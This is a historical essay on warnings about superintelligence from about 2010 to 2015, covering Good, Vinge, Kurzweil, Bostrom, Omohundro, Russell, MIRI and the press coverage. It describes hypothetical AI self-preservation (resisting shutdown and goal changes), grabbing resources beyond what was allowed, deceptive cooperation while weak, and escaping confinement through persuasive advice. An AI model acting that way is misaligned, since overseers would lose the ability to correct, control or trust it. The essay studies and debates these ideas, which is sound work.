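# Warnings about superintelligence in the early 2010s: how the public and experts received them, and what the skeptics argued

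## The people, organizations and ideas before 2014

Between about 2010 and 2016, a number of philosophers, scientists and technology executives warned that machines might become far more intelligent than people and then endanger humanity. The idea was old, but few people outside a small circle of researchers and futurists had discussed it before then. Public attention peaked in 2014 and 2015, after the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a dense book that became a best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk voiced similar fears. Many other prominent people, including the linguist Noam Chomsky, the psychologist Steven Pinker and several leading AI researchers, rejected the warnings.

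The skeptics rejected different claims. Whether superintelligence is near, whether it is possible and whether it would be dangerous are separate questions, but people on both sides often argued as though an answer to one settled the others. A person can believe that superintelligent machines are possible and would be dangerous but are centuries away, that nobody will ever build one, or that one may arrive soon and do no harm.

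### Terms

The usual definition of superintelligence, from Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Bostrom left open whether it would run on a digital computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they do much worse than a single brain in many fields; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

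Human-level AI means a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Researchers also call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some surveys use the phrase "high-level machine intelligence". The term is imprecise. For example, the guide for an online *Superintelligence Reading Group* described machines that replace almost all workers because they are cheap, but often do a worse job. It is unclear whether those machines are human-level. If replacing most workers were enough, farm machinery would have qualified long ago, since almost everyone used to farm. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as playing chess or labeling images.

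In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A recession is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile history of these ideas, objected to the second half of the definition, complaining that it puts nuclear holocaust on a level with a future in which people live sustainably and fairly but without major technological progress.

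Two further terms, the intelligence explosion and the singularity, are easiest to explain through the people who introduced them.

### From Turing to Vinge

Worries about machines overtaking people are older than electronic computers. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced them to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler warned that people were creating their own successors and urged his readers to destroy every machine. The mathematician Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

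The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine far surpassing every person at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is one of those activities. The machine it designed could then design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

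Good was hopeful about the result. He opened the paper by saying that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early, and he thought someone would more likely than not build one within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good also wrote about that condition elsewhere. Muehlhauser's timeline includes a 1959 paper in which Good wrote that the explosion could lead to a utopia or exterminate the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he responded to the suggestion that people could simply switch the power off, arguing that the machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association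 to study the problem and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, had used it in the 1950s for a point in accelerating technical progress beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) linked the word to the creation of intelligence greater than our own. He wrote that existing models of the future would stop working after that point. He named four ways to reach such intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

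Vinge based his timing largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Charles Platt, a fellow writer, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

He was more pessimistic than Good about controlling such machines. He argued that a mind that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually give them "helpful advice" that also set it free. He also argued that strict built-in rules would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favor the more dangerous machines. He listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible outcomes.

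Vinge also described what would happen if he were wrong. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against the possibility of machine minds, and some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If either group was right, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever develop a mind. In the meantime, he expected that "the general critics of machine sapience will have good press", because computers were still much weaker than brains.

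### Kurzweil's dates

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, brought these ideas to a wide readership and changed their emphasis. He described the singularity as a future period in which technological change becomes so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His central claim was that progress is exponential. He argued that people expect the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty, even though the rate of progress doubles every decade. On that assumption, the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

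Kurzweil forecast that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. He put the singularity at about 2045. In AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), researchers who study AI forecasts reconstructed the arithmetic behind the later date:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That buys at least 10²⁶ computations per second of new capacity each year.
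- All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶ computations per second, so the world will then add the equivalent of the whole human race every year.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second. Each year's new hardware will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil called only the last stage the singularity. AI Impacts could find no clear reason for that threshold, since machines equal to all of humanity would presumably disrupt the world in the early 2030s. The group also noted what it called a minor gap in his treatment of software. Kurzweil accepted that hardware alone was not enough. He expected researchers to learn the brain's methods by scanning and modeling it, and he argued that this knowledge was also growing exponentially. But even with exponential growth, the software can still be late, and AI Impacts found no calculation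 showing that it would be ready when the hardware was.

Bostrom had made a similar estimate in 1998. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and got roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second for the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had scaled up from the retina and got 10¹⁴. If computing power kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the fastest supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom was more cautious than Kurzweil. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was a case against it, and that he put the probability below 50%.

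### The worry about control

Kurzweil wrote that the singularity would amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations, and he gave a chapter of the book to the perils of new technology. But he expected people to merge with their machines until no distinction remained between them. If that happened, humanity would itself become the superintelligence and would not have to control the aims of a separate one.

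Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist and essayist, worried about a machine that stayed separate from humans and had the wrong goals. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom imagined people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. To solve it, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The disaster happens because the machine's makers specified its goal badly and it had the power to pursue that goal, not because it hated people or rebelled.

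The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found, distinguished its views from Kurzweil's style of forecasting. It said it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur, and it suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight rather than faster chips. It dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction. Its concern was that an AI indifferent to people might use the scarce resources they need to survive for something else. This concern did not depend on Kurzweil's date of 2045.

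### The organizations

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on July 27, 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Although the institute later warned about superintelligence, its stated purpose until 2007 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Its staff spent two years on a programming language for that purpose before canceling it. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and the investor Peter Thiel became an important donor.

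From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference for researchers, futurists and the general public. The name linked it to a broader, more optimistic movement. *Will Computers Take Over the World?* (2014), from the radio program Studio 360, reported that visitors to Singularity University, a separate venture in Silicon Valley, could pay $12,000 a week to hear Kurzweil and others lecture on the coming transformation. Singularity University bought the Summit in December 2012, and the institute put most of the money into a fund for a "Friendly AI team", according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012).

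The sale also led the institute to change its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, on January 30, 2013. In its announcement, MIRI (2013) said it had agreed to the change to avoid confusion with Singularity University. It had also learned from market research that researchers could feel awkward about working for an organization whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". By then MIRI had given up the conference and passed its training in rational thinking to another group, so it was left with only research.

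Research centres at two English universities studied the dangers of AI along with others, such as engineered diseases. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, in part to study existential risks, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. At Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012.

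None of this had yet made warnings about superintelligence very respectable. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, the writer Scott Alexander recalled that when he took up the subject around 2007, people usually told him to come back when someone believed this "besides random Internet crackpots".

### What AI could do, and the memory of AI winters

AI made striking advances in these years, but all of them were narrow. In February 2011 IBM's Watson, a question-answering program, beat the two most successful human champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson searched a large store of text for candidate answers and ranked them using statistical evidence. It could also make mistakes that no human champion would, such as answering "Toronto" to a final question in the category "U.S. Cities".

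The result that mattered most to researchers came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The Toronto network missed the right answer about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the best rival system. The basic method was decades old, but the team had far more labeled pictures to train on than earlier researchers, and cheap graphics chips to do the arithmetic. Technology companies soon began hiring specialists in this approach, called deep learning.

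DeepMind, a London company, said its goal was general intelligence. In December 2013 its researchers described a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score, and played three of them better than a human expert. Google bought the company in 2014 for about $500 million. Shane Legg, one of the founders, had written his dissertation on machine superintelligence. Slate Star Codex noted that the founders made the sale conditional on Google setting up an ethics board. So by early 2014 people who took the risk seriously were also working at Google.

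Many older researchers had seen excitement like this before, and had seen it end in an AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapse after AI fails to meet inflated promises. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had not produced the major impact its proponents had promised, and Britain cut most of its university AI research. American military funders also cut back. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules gathered from human specialists, but fell again when companies found them expensive to maintain and unreliable outside familiar cases.

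Bostrom argued that these failures proved little about the future. Computers in the 1970s had about the processing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI could not have succeeded then, however good the ideas were. He cited Moravec's explanation that the stagnation lasted so long because budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper. Researchers went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, and AI programs stayed at around a million instructions per second for decades. The success of 2012 gives this account some support, since it depended on cheap hardware. But hardware was not the only obstacle. By October 2005 the fastest supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the human brain's processing power, yet Bostrom reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

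Past forecasts gave researchers another reason for caution. Simon's twenty years had ended in 1985 and Good's century in 2000, with no such machine in sight. The computer scientist David McAllester recalled that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", used to answer that human-level AI would arrive in five to five hundred years. For researchers who had worked through an AI winter, bold public claims were also a practical threat, because the last round of broken promises had cost the field its funding.

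## The case for taking the risk seriously

People who took the risk seriously argued that human-level machines would probably lead to superintelligent ones. They also argued that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous unless its designers got its goals right, which would be hard.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2009 and then wrote out Good's idea as a numbered argument, so that opponents would have to say which premise they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++", or superintelligence, was as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

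1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on research.

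Chalmers supported the first premise in two ways. First, the brain appears to be a machine, in that its parts obey physical laws. If people learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior, the simulation will be AI. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. He accepted that someone could resist the second argument by holding that evolution needed enormous luck. He also thought the field's long record of failed predictions should make people more cautious. He judged intelligence only by behavior, so the argument doesn't require a conscious machine.

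The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods can't be extended to build a smarter one. For example, simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. But programmers can improve almost every program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Chalmers expected either that AI would come from a method that can be extended or that simulated brains would help people find one.

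The third premise is Good's argument about machines that design better machines. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. This depends on what Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis", that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If instead a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers replied that small differences in ability among people already make large differences to what they design. Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is some evidence for the thesis, but it only compares people with each other, and the gains in design ability might be quite different far above the human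 level.

Some critics objected to measuring intelligence at all. In a post for IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines them by comparison with people and also gives a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". This version requires only some ability, such as programming, for which an increase makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with that ability. That ability would explode, along with any others that rise with it. Chalmers thought it an open question which abilities those would be, but he found it more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

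Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to continue development. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not block the research, for fear that a foreign power would develop it first.

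Chalmers's argument concerns whether superintelligence is possible and, very loosely, when it might come, but it doesn't show that the result would be bad. He listed both a cure for all known diseases and an end to the human race among the possible outcomes.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher in California, tried to show why even a machine with a harmless goal might do harm. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several "drives", by which he meant tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers counteract them. His example in a talk that year was a robot that only wants to play chess. Without careful design, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, expected it to behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", for these reasons:

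- A better algorithm would help the robot in every future game, so it has a reason to improve itself.
- If someone changed its goal, it would play less chess in future, so it has a reason to protect the goal.
- It plays no chess when it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off.
- More computers, energy and matter would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them, whoever owns them.

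Omohundro also argued that such a machine would become more consistent over time. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel in circles forever, using up time and energy without gaining anything. A machine that could inspect its own design would have a reason to remove such flaws. If it removed them all, it would act like the ideal agents of economics, maximizing the expected value of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions to the drive to protect the goal. For example, a machine might add a desire for revenge to its goals, and show it to others, to deter attacks.

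Designers could try to prevent this by denying the machine access to its own code. Omohundro thought that a capable machine would try to get around the barrier, perhaps by building another machine to do what it could not. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that he had expected audiences to ask how to design safe systems, but that some people instead stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

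### Bostrom on goals and means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned these ideas into two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be brilliant in this sense and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach.

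The obvious objection is that a very intelligent being would discover what is morally right and then do it. Bostrom answered that even if moral facts exist, and even if they motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. His answer works partly because he defined intelligence narrowly. The thesis is only about what is possible, but he also argued that a goal such as calculating the digits of pi is probably much easier to program than human values, which bears on what is likely.

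The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate goals. Bostrom listed five: surviving, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He allowed more exceptions than Omohundro had. An agent might change its final goals so that others could trust its promises. An agent with good advisers might have little need to become more intelligent itself, and one with equally powerful rivals might lose more than it gained by expanding.

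Even a modest goal may be unsafe. Suppose a machine must make exactly 32 paperclips. It makes them but can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it checks again, then acquires more resources to check better. Each check is less useful than the last, but if acquiring resources has no downside for the machine and it has no other goal, it never has a reason to stop.

Together, the two theses imply that a machine's good behavior while it is weak would be poor evidence of how it would behave once it was powerful. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi might cooperate with people while that helps it produce more digits, then act against them as soon as it predicts that it could produce more without them.

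Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, combined these theses with the idea of an intelligence explosion. Brundage (2015) set out the steps of the argument in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a favorable but not uncritical review. An explosion might put a single project so far ahead that its machine could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were. People would then depend on the machine as gorillas now depend on people, a comparison Bostrom used to explain the stakes. The conclusion, as the philosopher Betz (2017) reconstructed it in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, is much weaker than a prediction of doom: an explosion is a serious possibility, and existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one.

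The catastrophe is the default because people find it hard to say exactly what they want. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, imagined telling a machine to keep people "safe and happy", which it might do by sealing everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. A superintelligent machine would presumably know that nobody had meant this, but it would be pursuing the goal its designers had actually given it. Bostrom considered many simple remedies, such as building an "oracle" that only answers questions, and concluded that most were more dangerous than they looked. He had some more promising proposals, but nobody could have built a safe machine from them.

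### Russell's optimization argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the shortest version of the case. In November 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and invited comments. Russell called his reply "Of Myths and Moonshine", after the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine". The Future of Humanity Institute later presented Russell's reply as a description of its own position.

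Russell wrote that the main concern was a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". AI researchers measure the quality of a decision by the expected utility of its results, using a utility function that a human designer presumably specifies. That function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. Any sufficiently capable system will also try to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task.

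He then argued that when a system optimizes an objective that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

For example, suppose a machine has ten units of effort to divide between speed, s, and safety checks, c, and people value s + 4√c. Because of the square root, the first unit of checks adds 4, while the fourth adds only about 1. The best split is c = 4 and s = 6, where a little more checking would add as much value as the lost speed would take away. The table compares people's actual objective with two that the designers might write down by mistake.

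| What the machine maximizes | Speed (s) | Checks (c) | Value to people (s + 4√c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| s + √c | 9.75 | 0.25 | 11.75 |
| s + 4√c | 6 | 4 | 14 |

In the first row, n is 2 and k is 1. The designers left checks out of the objective, and the machine cut them to zero only because they use effort that could go into speed. The second row shows that including checks in the objective is not enough if the designers give them too little weight.

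But the machine cuts checks to zero only because they share a budget with speed. The example also involves no powerful agent, so the designers can see that there are no checks and rewrite the formula. To get from this example to a catastrophe, Russell needs either his other premise, that a capable machine would resist correction, or a first mistake that nobody can undo.

Russell was more hopeful than Bostrom about a solution. In an answer to Edge's annual question, he proposed that machines learn what people value by watching what they do. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning would learn that the owner wants coffee, without wanting any itself. He admitted that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, which makes their values hard to infer from their behavior. But machines can learn from an enormous written and filmed record of human conduct, and companies that sell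 household robots and self-driving cars will have to solve part of the problem anyway.

### What the argument does not claim

These arguments don't require superintelligence to be near. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, quoted Bostrom's denial that his argument assumed people were "on the threshold of a big breakthrough". Bostrom thought leading AI researchers' forecasts were too early. Their median answer in a survey gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by about 2070. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quoted his response that a 10% chance of it not arriving by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low.

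The case for starting early was that making AI safe might take longer than making it capable. MIRI argued that a 200-year wait for human-level AI would be little comfort if making it safe would take 250 years. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, argued that the problem would take several decades of careful preparation, and only a handful of people were working on it, compared with thousands on climate change.

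Bostrom also didn't argue that people should never build superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Considering only the interests of people now alive, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the speed of takeoff

The weakest part of the case is the claim that machines would improve themselves very quickly. In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated it with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI might learn to improve its own design and go from unimpressive to unstoppable within weeks or less. People came to call this scenario "foom".

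He later supported it with evidence from human evolution. The human brain is about four times the size of the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative. Evolution can enlarge an organ fairly quickly, so if size were all that mattered, he argued, modern humans would have taken much less time to evolve. He concluded that better algorithms explained most of the difference between people and chimpanzees, and he thought a machine might find such improvements much faster than evolution had.

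Hanson also expected dramatic change. The world economy had doubled about every thousand years under farming and every fifteen under industry, and he thought machine intelligence might bring the doubling time down to weeks. But he didn't believe that one project could outrun everyone else. In a 2014 post that Brundage quoted, he argued that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks using many good components, so "there's no one place to improve it". Innovations come from all over an economy, and firms copy and buy them from each other, so a project that tried to develop all of them alone would fall behind.

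Neither side had strong evidence. People may outdo chimpanzees mostly because they pass on what they learn. If so, the history of the brain supports Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. But Hanson was extrapolating from only two changes in the growth rate, the arrival of farming and of industry, and neither involved machines that could design their successors.

Bostrom's book gave the disagreement a simple form. The rate at which a system's intelligence I grows equals the effort going into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance" R, meaning how hard it is to improve. Once the system does most of the work on itself, the effort grows with I, so that

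dI/dt = I/R, in suitable units.

How fast a self-improving machine gains intelligence depends on how R changes as it improves. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and if R falls, it grows even faster. If R rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows only linearly. If R rises with the square of intelligence, growth slows down, even though the machine is putting increasing effort into improving itself.

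Other researchers gave reasons to doubt that R would stay low. Katja Grace, who studied AI forecasts, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly affects how fast it improves. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio suggested that AI might hit a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity. He thought the same wall might explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent.

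Bostrom accepted that a slow takeoff was possible. A slow takeoff would weaken the argument considerably, since people would have time to notice a badly chosen goal and rival machines could keep each other in check. But goals would still be hard to specify, and many machines with slightly wrong objectives could together do great damage.

### Would real machines act as maximizers?

Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell all reasoned about machines that choose whatever action best serves a fixed goal. Actual AI programs didn't obviously work like that. An ordinary chess program searches only through positions on a board, which don't include its off switch, so it can't try to protect itself, however well it plays. The robot in Omohundro's example must also understand the room, the people in it and its own place among them, and use all of that knowledge to play chess.

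Two MIRI researchers, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), put the argument into mathematics in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divided the universe into regions and gave an agent a score for the state of each one. The agent can have reason to take resources from a region where people live, even if that region's state makes no difference to its score. Extra resources never reduce its options and often increase them, so if it can recover whatever it uses in extracting them, it loses nothing by doing so and gains whenever its best plan elsewhere needs them. The model is also a reply to the suggestion that intelligent machines would become ethical because cooperation benefits them. In the model, the agent trades with others only while trade brings it more than taking things by force.

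The proof is simple, as the paper acknowledges, and it assumes the point in dispute. The agent in the model considers every feasible plan and picks the best. A real machine could have inconsistent aims, or habits that work only in familiar situations, or no aims beyond its current task. Omohundro would reply that inconsistency wastes resources, so a self-improving machine would remove it. Bostrom didn't entirely agree. He pointed out that an agent loses little from its inconsistencies unless someone exploits them, and that removing them takes effort.

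MIRI's more practical reply was that people would build such machines on purpose. Planning and scientific reasoning are useful, so companies have a strong incentive to build systems that do both better and in more areas. This seems a better argument than the one from inconsistency because it relies on what customers will pay for, but it doesn't show how closely a useful planner would resemble a perfect maximizer. Nobody could check in 2014, because no machine could yet plan across many areas of ordinary life. Researchers began testing capable AI agents for this kind of behavior only about a decade later.

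## How the warnings reached the press and the public

Most people who heard about these arguments got them from news stories, often as remarks by a famous person, and never read Chalmers, Omohundro or Bostrom. The press first covered the subject widely in November 2012, when Cambridge announced its research centre. By January 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all given their own warnings.

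### The Cambridge centre, 2012

On November 25, 2012, the University of Cambridge announced plans for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Huw Price, a co-founder, said that intelligence might escape the constraints of biology "this century or next". He added that nobody could predict this with certainty, and that the uncertainty was a reason to study it.

The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* had a picture of the robot from the *Terminator* films. According to the story, the scientists said it would be "dangerous" to dismiss concerns of a potential robot uprising. Hui's (2012) Associated Press report, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, quoted Price's own words, which don't mention an uprising. He said dismissing the concerns was dangerous because nobody knew how serious the risks were or when they might arise. Both reports quoted his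 worry about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us".

A remark by Jaan Tallinn, another founder, changed even more. In the university's announcement, Price recalled Tallinn saying that "in his pessimistic moments" he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. One headline turned this into "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer", presenting Tallinn's occasional feeling about his own risk as a fact about every reader. Price's own account also changed. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, published in The New York Times, Price (2013) wrote that Tallinn thought the two chances were equal, and didn't mention the pessimistic moments.

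A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, collected these headlines and tried to explain them. According to the post, editors like the contrast between a staid old university and the wild threats it studies. They illustrate automation gone wrong with the picture everyone knows, even when the researchers have explained that the real threat is different. News outlets also copy each other, and journalists form their own impressions from the earlier pictures. The post argued that readers then apply a "silliness heuristic," judging a message by its surface, so that anything connected with a silly thing looks silly too. This is plausible, but the post gave evidence only about the headlines, not about how readers reacted.

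Researchers could not easily avoid the problem. According to the post, a bland phrase such as "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions" would keep the robots out of the newspapers, but neither the public nor grantmakers would then care about the results.

The coverage made the term "existential risk" better known. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched British newspapers for articles that mentioned both the term and AI, and found about 200 published between 2007 and 2023. She credited the Cambridge centre with bringing the term to the media's attention. Kurzweil, who had been prominent in the 2000s, no longer appeared in the articles she found from after 2007. Her search would have missed any article that described the danger without using the term.

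### Barrat's book and the Independent article

In 2013 James Barrat, an American documentary filmmaker, published *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, a popular book whose title echoes Good's remark about a last invention. Brundage later counted it among the journalistic books on the subject that preceded Bostrom's, and found Bostrom's book clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature.

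The first warning from a very famous person came in spring 2014. Stephen Hawking wrote an article with Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, prompted by *Transcendence*, a new Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine. The Huffington Post had published a version by April 22, which one blogger reposted as *We should take Skynet seriously*, after the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. The British newspaper The Independent printed the article on May 1.

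The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* listed the dangers in chronological order: autonomous weapons, economic disruption, and then machines that nobody could control. On the last danger, the authors wrote that no physical law prevents particles from being organized to compute better than a human brain does, and that "an explosive transition is possible". They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes did serious research on the problem.

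They gave no date for superintelligence, but they compared the situation to a message from a superior alien civilization announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. The aliens in that comparison are certain to come, and fairly soon, so readers who concluded that the authors thought the same of superintelligent machines had some reason to.

The headline named only Hawking, although the line below it mentioned "a group of leading scientists". Hawking was probably not the organizer, since The Humanist's *COSMIC QUEST*, an interview with Tegmark, said that Tegmark had "rallied" him and the others. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell also had a stake in institutes they praised. All three were advisers to the Cambridge centre, as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted a few days later, and Tegmark had co-founded another of the four institutes, the Future of Life Institute. The biographical notes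 under the article mentioned neither connection.

The university described the article as a call for more research on possible risks. The technology site TechRadar ran the headline "Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control," but the original article mentioned Siri, Apple's voice assistant, only as one sign of how much companies were investing in AI.

### Musk, Hawking and Gates

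On August 2, 2014, Elon Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On October 24, he took questions at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He said he was increasingly inclined to want some regulatory oversight, to make sure people didn't do "something very foolish". He added that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", and that HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison.

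Press reports soon presented Musk's guess as a certainty. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, wrote that Musk had given his warning "in no uncertain terms". Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against ‘summoning the demon’ of AI* described the purpose of regulation as preventing machines from "enslaving humanity". The International Business Times headline began "Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola". But the references to the demon and the film came from Musk himself.

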